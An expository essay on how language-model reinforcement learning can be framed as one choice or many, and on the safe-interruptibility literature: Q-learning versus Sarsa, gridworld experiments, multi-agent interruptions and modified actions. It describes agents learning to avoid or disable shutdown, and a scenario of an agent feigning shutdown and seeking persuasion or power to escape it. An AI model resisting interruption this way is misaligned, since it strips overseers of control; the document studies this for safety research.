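# One choice or many: token-level and bandit models of language-model reinforcement learning, and what counts as an interruption

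## How training treats an answer as one choice or as many

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, its action is scored with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward actions more likely. Researchers worked out most of the theory for game-playing programs and robots. Since 2022 developers have also used reinforcement learning at scale on large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In one common version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer and computes the reward, for instance 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for anything else.

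The two standard ways to describe a language model's answer are as one choice or as a series of choices, one for each token. The choice of description makes no difference for much everyday training, but it matters for the AI safety question of whether training teaches a system to avoid interruption. Since 2016 researchers have proved theorems about which learning algorithms have that effect. The agents in those proofs act step by step, like a robot crossing a floor. A language model working on a maths problem looks like such an agent only if each token counts as a choice.

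### One prompt, two descriptions

A model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the answer is 408. A program compares the last number with the stored solution and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model picks each token according to its *policy*, written π, which is the set of probabilities the network gives to every possible next token, given the text so far. Training changes the policy by changing the network's parameters, θ.

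A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical model of a task with many steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and each new state depend only on the current state and action. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there on, often with less weight on later rewards. To weight them, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its value.

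A *contextual bandit* is a much simpler model, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In each round, the learner sees a context, chooses one action (called "pulling an arm"), and receives one reward. Its choice doesn't affect the next round's context.

In the bandit framing of language-model training, the prompt is the context x, the whole answer y is the action, and the reward is R(x, y). Training looks for parameters that maximise the expected reward:

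J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(· | x).

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about two thousand trillion possible three-token answers, each a separate arm. No algorithm tries them all, and the policy selects an arm by generating the answer token by token.

In the token-level framing, the state at step t is the prompt plus the text so far, sₜ = (x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The action is the next token, yₜ, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. The reward is 0 at every step until the model emits its end-of-answer token, when it is R(x, y). The discount factor is 1.

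| | Bandit framing | Token-level framing |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has before it | the prompt x | the prompt plus the text so far, sₜ |
| Action | the whole answer y | the next token yₜ |
| What follows an action | the reward, and the round ends | a text longer by one token |
| Reward | R(x, y), once | 0 until the last token, then R(x, y) |
| Choices per answer | 1 | as many as there are tokens |

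Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write out both the token-level and bandit versions and show that they have the same objective, since the token rewards of an answer add up to R(x, y). The token-level version is an unusual decision process because appending a token to a text always works, unlike moving a robot, whose wheels may slip. All the randomness is therefore in the policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see this as the main appeal of the bandit view, since there are no unknown dynamics to explore and simpler methods are enough. Researchers still dispute whether the token-level framing is anything more than a bandit model described differently.

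Developers have long mixed the two models. In the classic recipe for training on human preferences, they fit the reward to whole answers, as in a bandit model, and then optimise the policy token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) called this a contradiction.

In longer tasks, where a model converses or calls tools, an engineer can treat each complete turn as one action, a unit between the token and the whole task. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes a single-turn task under this framing as a contextual bandit, and a multi-turn task as an ordinary Markov decision process with a real environment. The token-level framing can also describe multi-turn tasks, but its transitions are no longer certain, because text that the model did not write, such as a search result or an error message, enters the state between turns.

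### Why the discount is nearly always 1

Theorists need the discount factor γ to be below 1 when a task might go on forever, because the sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit. A language model's answer ends when the model emits its end-of-answer token or reaches a maximum length, so the sum is finite and γ can be 1. Setting γ to 1 also suits a reward that scores the answer as a whole. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that giving early tokens less credit would be arbitrary.

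Discounting would also drastically shrink the reward for early tokens. If γ were 0.999, the first token of a 5,000-token answer would receive less than 1 per cent of the final reward, and answers to hard problems can run to 100,000 tokens. As Yang and colleagues note, a discount would favour short answers, which some developers might want, but almost nobody uses it that way. Lambert expects discounting to become relevant again for agents whose steps are real, separate decisions, such as tool calls.

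### The identity that links the two framings

Most language-model training uses a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change θ so that expected reward rises fastest. In the bandit framing it takes one trick to find. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

In words: sample some answers, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

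The model writes an answer token by token, so the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ).

Now take the token-level side. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from a general Markov decision process, where the probability of a whole episode contains both the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's part does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero and it drops out. What remains is

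∇J = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)],

where Gₜ is the return from step t. With one reward at the very end and no discount, the return is the same from every step: Gₜ = R(x, y) for all t. (*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, from 2025, identifies this as the core formula of several popular algorithms.) Move R(x, y) outside the sum, and the token-level gradient becomes the bandit gradient.

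With the plain policy gradient, the token-level and bandit framings give exactly the same update for each sampled answer, not only on average, so nobody can tell from the update which framing was intended.

Calling tokens "actions" therefore does not, by itself, let training single out a mistake. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 correctly writes that 17 × 20 is 340, but then writes that 17 × 4 is 78. Its answer is 418, which gets a reward of 0, and training gives the correct first step and the mistake the same weight. Likewise, when an answer is correct, training reinforces a pointless detour as much as the step that mattered.

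### The group baseline

With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer gets a weight of 0 in the plain gradient, so it does not change the parameters. The plain gradient is also very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b and use R(x, y) − b as the weight. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on y, because any fixed multiple of ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own answers.

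DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers reach 408, the correct result, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's value. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

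Strictly, the average includes the answer being judged, which breaks the condition on b, but the effect is trivial. Han and Hu show that leaving the answer out of its own average gives the same estimate up to a constant factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, which the learning rate absorbs. The original version of GRPO also divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert explains that this gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers get the same reward, and a later variant drops the division for that reason.

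### Where the framings part

The identity requires a single final reward, no discount, fresh samples from the current policy, and one baseline for the whole answer. Real systems often violate at least one of these conditions. Some violations affect only how noisy the gradient is, but others matter more because they change what the training maximises.

**A value estimate for each prefix.** Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the algorithm behind the first large wave of preference training, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from any partial answer. Write V(s) for the prediction at state s. After "17 × 20 is 340" it might be 0.9, and after the slip to 78 it might fall to 0.2. The tokens that made the slip now take most of the blame. The basic quantity is

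δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

the reward at this step plus the predicted future, less what the critic had predicted a moment earlier.

This is *bootstrapping*, which means using an estimate, V(sₜ₊₁), in place of the reward that the rest of the answer will actually earn. If the critic is exact, δₜ is right on average. If not, the critic's errors carry over into the policy, and Shen and colleagues describe the trade-off as less noise but more bias. PPO has a setting that can be adjusted from full reliance on the critic's next prediction to using only the actual outcome. GRPO always uses the actual outcome. Bootstrapping is impossible in the bandit framing because there is no later state whose value could be estimated.

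Critics have become less common for practical reasons. Shen and colleagues report that a critic roughly doubles memory and computation and becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary. Accordingly, Yang and colleagues find that bootstrapping is largely unexplored in current language-model training, although it is routine elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

Developers sometimes add a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference copy of the model, or a score for each reasoning step. The return then differs from token to token. With no discount, a bandit algorithm given the sum of an answer's rewards would still get the same gradient on average. The token-level version differs only in being less noisy, because it credits each token only with the rewards that come after it.

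**Weights and clipping for single tokens.** To see why these exist one needs the difference between *on-policy* and *off-policy* learning. An on-policy method learns the value of the behaviour that the agent actually follows. An off-policy method learns about some other behaviour, often the best one available. Q-learning is the textbook off-policy case. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and moves it towards

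r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the value of the best next action a′ in the next state s′. The agent may then do something else entirely. The maximum does not change. (Q-learning bootstraps as well, since Q(s′, a′) is an estimate.)

Policy gradients are derived for on-policy data, but Lambert reports that most training runs are slightly off-policy in practice. Separate machines generate the answers and update the parameters, and keeping them perfectly synchronised would leave chips idle, so the answers often come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Language-model engineers call this "off-policy", a term also used for methods like Q-learning, which learns the value of the best behaviour whatever the agent does. GRPO with a correction for stale data still differs from Q-learning because it aims to improve the model's own current behaviour.

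The correction multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. If the whole answer is treated as one choice, this ratio is the product of all the token ratios, so small discrepancies compound. If every token ratio were 1.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens would get a weight of about 22,000. Token-by-token ratios stay close to 1, which is why PPO and the usual form of GRPO use them. But Han and Hu prove that the two corrections estimate gradients of different objectives. The whole-answer ratio estimates the gradient of J. The token ratios correct the probability of each token choice but not the distribution of partial answers, which still comes from the old policy, so they estimate the gradient of a substitute objective that approximates J only while the two policies are close.

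PPO and GRPO also *clip* the update for each token. Once a token's ratio has moved past a fixed margin in the direction the reward favours, that token gets no further push, though other tokens in the same answer still may. Lambert warns that clipping can exclude rare but important tokens from the update, such as a key step in an argument to which the model at first gave a low probability. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a later algorithm, therefore returns to a single ratio per answer, scaled for length. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer, which the plain policy gradient does not require. In Lambert's toy calculation, each token of a four-token answer gets a gradient of 0.25, while each token of a seven-token answer with the same reward gets 0.14.

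A typical GRPO run uses the bandit framing for its reward and baseline and the token-level framing for its importance weights and clipping. Which framing applies therefore depends on the part of the update in question.

### Three meanings of "interruptible"

The word causes at least as much confusion as "off-policy" does.

In governance and engineering, an interruptible system is one that its operators can pause, redirect or stop at any moment, by means that the system cannot tamper with. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with something like a stop button. Interruptibility in this sense is a property of the machinery around the model, so a developer can provide it without changing the training.

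The second meaning concerns learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement-learning agents, states the problem as "How can we design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions?" If a shutdown yields a return of 0, an agent that expects more than 0 from carrying on has an incentive to prevent the shutdown, and one that expects less than 0 has an incentive to cause it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates this from the first meaning. Adding a rule that sometimes lets another policy choose the actions makes any policy interruptible, but the override may also change what the agent learns. *Safe interruptibility* also requires that the agent still learn to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

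The third meaning concerns how well a model performs when it is interrupted. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped open-weight models part-way through their reasoning on maths and programming problems and made them answer immediately. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning completed. On harder problems, though, models that were stopped early often continued reasoning inside the answer, which sometimes grew to ten times its normal length. When the researchers inserted a correction to the problem late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent. The study trained no models, so it does not show whether training would give a model any reason to avoid interruption.

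The theorems and everything that follows here concern the second meaning. A system can meet the other two without meeting this one. For example, a model can give a usable answer wherever someone cuts it off and still have learned to make cuts less likely. Even if a developer installs a working stop button, the updates that follow each press can train the system to avoid situations in which people press it.

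## The warehouse robot and the first interruptibility theorems

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces its problem with the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot's owner sets a reward of 1 for it and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, and the robot gets no reward.

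With the shutdowns, a trip outside earns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, or 0.5 on average. Sorting earns 0.6, so a robot that learns from its rewards will learn to stay indoors. If it rained less than 40 per cent of the time, the robot would still go out. The shutdowns have become part of the task the robot learns from, even though the person who brings it in only wants to keep it dry and nobody has decided that sorting matters more than carrying.

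These figures compare one job with another. The paper's diagram also has a step with reward 0 for walking out of the door. If that step counts, a trip averages only 0.5 per step even in dry weather. To keep the example working, we assume from here on that each job is a separate episode with no discount.

Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward function is correct and ask how people can intervene during learning without teaching the agent something that isn't in the reward function. A robot that learns to stay indoors is a mild example of this problem, and an agent that learns to disable the button used to interrupt it is a more serious one.

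The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, saw the paper as work on one piece of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building agents that help their operators correct, improve or replace them. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), some earlier work had tried to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, whereas Orseau and Armstrong tried to make them indifferent to people overriding their everyday actions.

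### An interruption as a change of policy

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward after an interruption, to cancel the bias. The 2016 paper instead treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which a different policy picks the actions. It does not modify rewards or observations.

The new description treats a shutdown as the robot's own action of standing still. Carrying a box gives a reward of 1 and standing still gives 0, whether or not anyone interrupts. In the first description, interruptions halved the average reward for trying to carry a box. In the new one, they only make the robot try less often, and the environment stays the same.

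Orseau and Armstrong regard this as half of the solution. The other half depends on whether the learning algorithm values a trip outside by the reward the robot actually received or by the reward it could have received.

An *interruption scheme* has three parts, written (I, θ, π_INT):

- **I**, the initiation function, takes the history of actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
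- **θₜ** is a number between 0 and 1 for each step t, which limits how likely an interruption is to take hold.
- **π_INT**, the interruption policy, chooses the actions during an interruption. It might back the robot away from the cliff or stop all movement.

At each step the agent follows π_INT with probability θₜ I(h), where h is the history, and otherwise follows its own policy π, known as the base policy. The result is the interrupted policy:

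INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

Suppose it is raining, the operator has pressed the button (so I = 1), and θ is 0.9. The robot then stands still with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows its own policy, for example by carrying the box.

I and θ give the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. They belong to the agent, so its designers can set them. The press itself reaches the agent as an observation from its environment. Orseau and Armstrong therefore warn against reading I and θ as a model of the operator, with θ as the chance that somebody presses the button.

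### Why the button must sometimes fail

When θ is below 1, the button sometimes doesn't work during training. The proofs depend on this, because an agent can be sure of learning the best behaviour only if it keeps trying every action in every state. If the robot stood still after every press, it would never carry a box in the rain, and so would never learn the reward for doing so. Operators want a button that works, so the definition also requires θₜ to approach 1 as training goes on.

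The paper gives two schedules that meet both demands. They apply to an ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Let n be the number of times the agent has visited a state. One schedule sets

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. The chance that the agent both escapes interruption and explores is then at least cc′/n. Those chances shrink, but their sum over all visits is infinite, which is enough to guarantee that the agent tries every action again and again without end. With c′ = 1, the robot ignores one press in a hundred after 10,000 visits to a state.

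The other schedule uses the total number of steps t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. It is much slower. After a million steps, with c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about one press in fourteen.

Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that endless repetition isn't always enough for agents that learn from the total reward of whole episodes. Such an agent estimates the value of the base policy from interrupted episodes by giving extra weight to episodes that interruptions have made rare. In Armstrong's counterexample, the base policy chooses equally between rewards of −1 and −3, so the correct value is −2, while the interruption policy always takes the −3. The probability of interruption in episode n is 1 − 1/(n log n). Episodes with the −1 keep occurring, but each has weight n log n, which is enough to outweigh everything before it, so the estimate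 never converges. If the probability rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/log n, the estimates converge.

### The definition

To state exactly what safe interruptibility requires, let hₜ be the history up to step t, generated while the agent follows the interrupted policy INT_θ(π). Let V(π, hₜ) be the discounted reward to expect after that history if the agent follows π with no further interruptions, and let π* be the best possible policy. Then π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is some sequence θₜ tending to 1 for which

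V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

The strong version lets people interrupt the agent for t steps, then rules out interruptions and compares the agent with the best policy from that point on. The agent's shortfall must shrink to zero as t grows. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall over the first t steps shrink to zero, which allows occasional lapses, such as bouts of exploration.

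The definition doesn't require the agent to collect as much reward as it can while people are interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that an agent that does this can fail to meet the definition.

The agent starts in state s₁, with a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂ and force the agent to take b. Let θ be at least 0.5.

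| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 2 | at most 1.75 |
| Stay in s₁ by taking b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The 2 is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, and the 1.8 is 0.9 times that sum. The 1.75 is an upper bound. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the first step. At the second step it gets 1 at most half the time, which adds at most 0.25 after discounting. All later steps together add at most 0.5, even with a reward of 1 at each.

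An agent that maximises reward in the presence of interruptions therefore stays in s₁ and is never interrupted, because it never reaches s₂. Even without the button, this behaviour earns 0.2 less than the best policy at every step, forever, so the agent is not even weakly safely interruptible. The policy that always takes a satisfies the definition trivially, since it is the best policy when there are no interruptions. But it earns less than 1.8 while interruptions last, so here a safely interruptible agent has to give up some reward.

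A developer could avoid all this by training an agent without interruptions and adding the button afterwards. The theorems apply to agents that are still learning when people interrupt them.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and the term that matters

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, keeps the same kind of table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both algorithms move one entry towards a target, by a fraction α called the learning rate:

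Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The Q-learning and Sarsa update rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so if an interruption has picked that action, it affects the estimate stored in the table.

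In the robot's case, half of its trips are dry, and carrying a box pays 1. On the other half the operator presses the button. Suppose that carrying a box in the rain would also have paid 1. Under Q-learning the value of going outside approaches 1, because carrying is the best action in either kind of weather. Under Sarsa, once exploration has faded, the value approaches

½ × 1 + ½ × [(1 − θ) × 1 + θ × 0] = 1 − θ/2.

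When θ rises above 0.8, this drops below the 0.6 for sorting, and the Sarsa robot stays indoors. If rain damaged the robot and the reward function accounted for the damage, the Q-learning robot would learn about it from its own occasional trips in the rain and would learn nothing from being repeatedly stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof is short because earlier researchers had already shown that the Q-learning table converges to the correct values as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This holds whichever policy picks the actions, so interruptions can slow the learning but don't change the values it converges to.

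They prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Its table converges to the values of the interrupted policy, so in the two-state example a Sarsa agent learns to stay in s₁.

*Safe Sarsa* fixes this by changing one line of Sarsa. When computing the target, it replaces the action the agent actually took next with a fresh a′ drawn from the base policy π. Even if the agent is standing still in the rain, the update uses the action it would have chosen for itself.

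| Algorithm | Where a′ in the target comes from | Learned value of going outside | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest estimate in s′ | 1 | yes, strongly |
| Sarsa | the action actually taken, interrupted or not | 1 − θ/2 | no |
| Safe Sarsa | a fresh draw from the base policy | 1 | yes, strongly |

Orseau and Armstrong explain the split by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Safe Sarsa fits that explanation poorly, since it learns the value of the agent's own current policy. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) later extended the Q-learning result to any rule that alters an agent's actions. They found that the on-policy/off-policy division doesn't predict how an algorithm responds to such changes.

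*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports a small test of the theory that used neural networks instead of tables. An agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, losing it 1 point of reward per step. A button on a slightly longer route disables the interruption. The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method based on the policy gradient, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theorem predicts.

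To get this result with Rainbow, the researchers had to change their code so that, after an interruption, it updated the value of the action the agent had carried out, not the one it had proposed. They had also switched off a standard feature that adds up the actual rewards of several steps before using an estimate, because it would have made the learning partly on-policy. An algorithm derived from Q-learning can therefore lose the property through an ordinary engineering choice.

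### An agent for any computable world

Tables of states and actions suit small tasks. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to know whether a far more capable learner could be safely interruptible, partly because other writers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its expected reward.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" starts from an idealised agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter devised for all deterministic computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program without randomness could simulate. The agent goes through a list of all such programs, finds the first one that fits everything it has seen, and follows the best plan for that program's world. From time to time it explores by acting at random for a stretch of steps, and these stretches get longer over time. The agent is uncomputable, so no computer could run it.

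The original agent started exploring at step t with probability 1/t. Because exploration was so rare, θ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the exploration rate to roughly 1/√t, which allows θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 0.93 after a million steps. They also stop the agent from changing its plan between bouts of exploration, which simplifies the proof. The modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

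The argument is by elimination. Suppose the agent settled on a wrong program and kept losing reward as a result. Then some sequence of actions of limited length would expose the mistake. Eventually the agent will try that whole sequence during random exploration without being interrupted, and it will rule the program out.

This shows that great intelligence and reward-seeking don't by themselves force an agent to fight its off-switch, but acting as if the switch will never work again could still be harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe how in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. An agent might plan as though the shutdown signal will never come, but learn that its operators expect the switch to work and would scrap any agent that ignored it. Its best plan may then be to "play dead", pretending to shut down when they press the switch. Playing dead reduces its reward, so the agent may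 also try to persuade people or gain power to avoid having to do it.

Ebtekar and Cohen's own design is another uncomputable agent for general environments, and it too plans as if it would never have to give up control. It hands control to a trusted mentor policy at random times, less often as time passes, and also whenever its forecast of future reward falls below a fixed threshold. They build in the belief that very large losses are possible, although real rewards never go below zero, so that unfamiliar situations lower the forecast and the agent is cautious. They expect this to be more robust than a button because the trigger is internal. But they concede that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

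### What the proofs require

The definitions are broad. They assume an agent that acts in discrete steps, a history of its actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor strictly below 1. They do not require that the history can be summarized as a "state" or that the agent can return to where it has been.

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa need much more:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
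- Rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/k at the k-th update qualifies. The updates are then large enough in total to correct any starting error, but shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.
- The base policy becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that random exploration fades to nothing.
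- The interrupted policy still tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- θₜ tends to 1 in every state.

In this part of the paper, the initiation function and the interruption policy also depend only on the current state. Orseau and Armstrong say that most of the results don't need this assumption and that it mainly simplifies the proofs.

The theorems' guarantees all concern the limit of infinite training. They put no bound on how far interruptions can bias an agent after a finite number of steps.

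Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing the guarantees, and whether every algorithm has an easy repair like the one for Sarsa. They are unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without a table of values. These methods include policy gradients, the usual choice in the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Orseau co-wrote, lists both policy gradient and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, but adds that a simple modification can sometimes fix on-policy algorithms.

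Orseau and Armstrong's last question is about interruptions that the agent can predict, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. or one announced in advance. Operators would want the agent to accept the shutdown and prepare for it, for instance by putting down whatever it is carrying. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to prepare. They suspect that this problem needs a completely different solution.

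### A test for each update

A year later, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a different definition in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The paper considers several agents learning together. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning often never settles, so a definition based on reaching the best policy is of little use.

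"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate despite a small penalty. It learns this from the interruptions to Adam's car, without ever being interrupted itself. Adam can still take control whenever he likes, but he no longer dares to brake.

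*Dynamic safe interruptibility* sets two conditions, which must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy. First, some sequence θₜ tending to 1 must leave the agents trying every action in every state infinitely often. Second, at every step,

P(Qₜ₊₁ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here aₜ is the action carried out, and Qₜ denotes all the agents' current tables. Given those tables, the state and the action, the whole distribution of the next update, not just its average, must not depend on the interruption rate.

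The second condition suits real training better than a limit does, because real training always stops. One can check it by reading the update rule, and if it holds, it holds at every step. When the robot has just stepped out into the rain, Sarsa's update to "go outside" depends on whether the robot then carries a box or stands still. The probability of each depends on θ, so Sarsa fails the condition. Q-learning's update uses the best available action whatever θ is. El Mhamdi and colleagues call rules like Q-learning's *neutral*, and prove that a single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration is dynamically safely interruptible.

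The condition on exploration still refers to infinite time. One of the paper's two schedules for meeting it also seems to contain a mistake. With a single agent, ε and 1 − θ each shrink as 1/n, so their product shrinks as 1/n² and has a finite sum, but the condition requires an infinite sum. The logarithmic schedule and Orseau and Armstrong's version with √n don't have this problem.

In a run of limited length, interruptions can also affect what the agent learns because the second condition governs what it learns from a given state and action, but not how often it meets them. Interruptions that keep pushing a robot into one corner of the warehouse give it many updates about that corner and few about the rest. Two robots with the same neutral rule can therefore finish with different tables if people interrupt one more than the other. The paper acknowledges that interruptions can favour one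 stable outcome over another in this way.

A peer reviewer of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* asked whether either definition implies the other, and neither does. An agent that explores but never changes its table satisfies the dynamic definition because it makes no updates for interruptions to affect, but it fails Orseau and Armstrong's because it never learns the best policy. An agent whose updates depend on interruptions a little less each time could still reach the best policy, and so satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition while violating the dynamic one at every step. Another reviewer pointed out that the analysis covers only tables of values, while most applications need neural networks. In a network, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others, so uneven visits to states could do more damage. El Mhamdi and colleagues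 mention that a network might overfit the states into which interruptions push the agent.

### When throwing data away is safe

With several agents, a neutral rule is enough if each agent can see what all the others did. If each sees only its own action, Q-learning fails. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 when they match. Interruptions force the second agent to pick 1, which it already prefers. When the first agent picks 0, it gets the reward only if the second is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε at 0.1, that is 5 per cent without interruptions and 0.5 per cent when θ is 0.9. The first agent's updates therefore depend on θ, even though it uses Q-learning.

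El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by discarding data from every step in which an agent was interrupted. They assume that after each step every agent receives a signal showing whether this happened. They prove that agents who see only their own actions are dynamically safely interruptible if they discard this data, use a neutral rule and explore enough.

Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that removing interrupted histories can itself introduce bias, so this recipe does not work in general. They cite an example from a short online note, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent chooses between action a, worth γ/3, and the better action b, worth γ/2. Action a leads to a state from which the agent moves at random either to a good outcome or to a state s₃, where an interruption always follows. If every episode that contains an interruption is deleted, all the remaining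 episodes that began with a have the good outcome, so a appears to be worth 2γ/3. The agent then switches to a and is interrupted more often than before.

The two results are consistent because they remove data on different grounds. In the pruning theorem, an interruption depends on the situation before the agents act. Given the state and the joint action, it is independent of the reward and the next state, so the remaining steps are a fair sample of what each action leads to. In the note's example, whether an episode is kept depends on the outcome of the first action, so deleting the whole episode also deletes the record that a can lead to s₃. Pruning single steps would have kept that record and removed only the interrupted step that followed.

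Single-step pruning also goes wrong if interruptions depend on outcomes. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a case where interruptions occur only when an action leads to one particular state. If the agent discards all those steps, it learns that the state can't be reached.

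## When the executed action differs from the chosen one

A person pressing a stop button is only one reason why a robot might not do what its policy selected. A worn motor can turn it the wrong way, and a safety filter can swap a dangerous movement for a mild one. Engineers who compress a network to fit a small chip also change some of its choices. Langlois and Everitt cover all these cases with one model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It consists of an ordinary Markov decision process plus a rule,

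P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The policy selects the *chosen action*, and the rule determines the *executed action*. Rewards and new states depend only on the executed action.

If nothing interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). An interruption is the special case where P_A mixes the agent's policy with an interruption policy. P_A takes the agent's whole policy as input, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's initiation function depends only on what has happened so far. P_A can therefore describe a supervisor who first tests the policy in a simulation, or who examines the network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look right.

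### Four objectives that come apart

Reinforcement-learning algorithms define the best policy in several ways. In an ordinary Markov decision process these definitions agree, so an algorithm can use whichever is most convenient. When something modifies the chosen actions, the definitions can lead to different policies.

The most direct objective is *reward maximisation*, which means finding the policy that collects the most reward when the agent runs it with any modifications to its actions in place. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies, adding up the reward from each, and moving towards the ones that did well. They ignore the individual steps and use only the total reward, so anything that affects the total affects what they learn.

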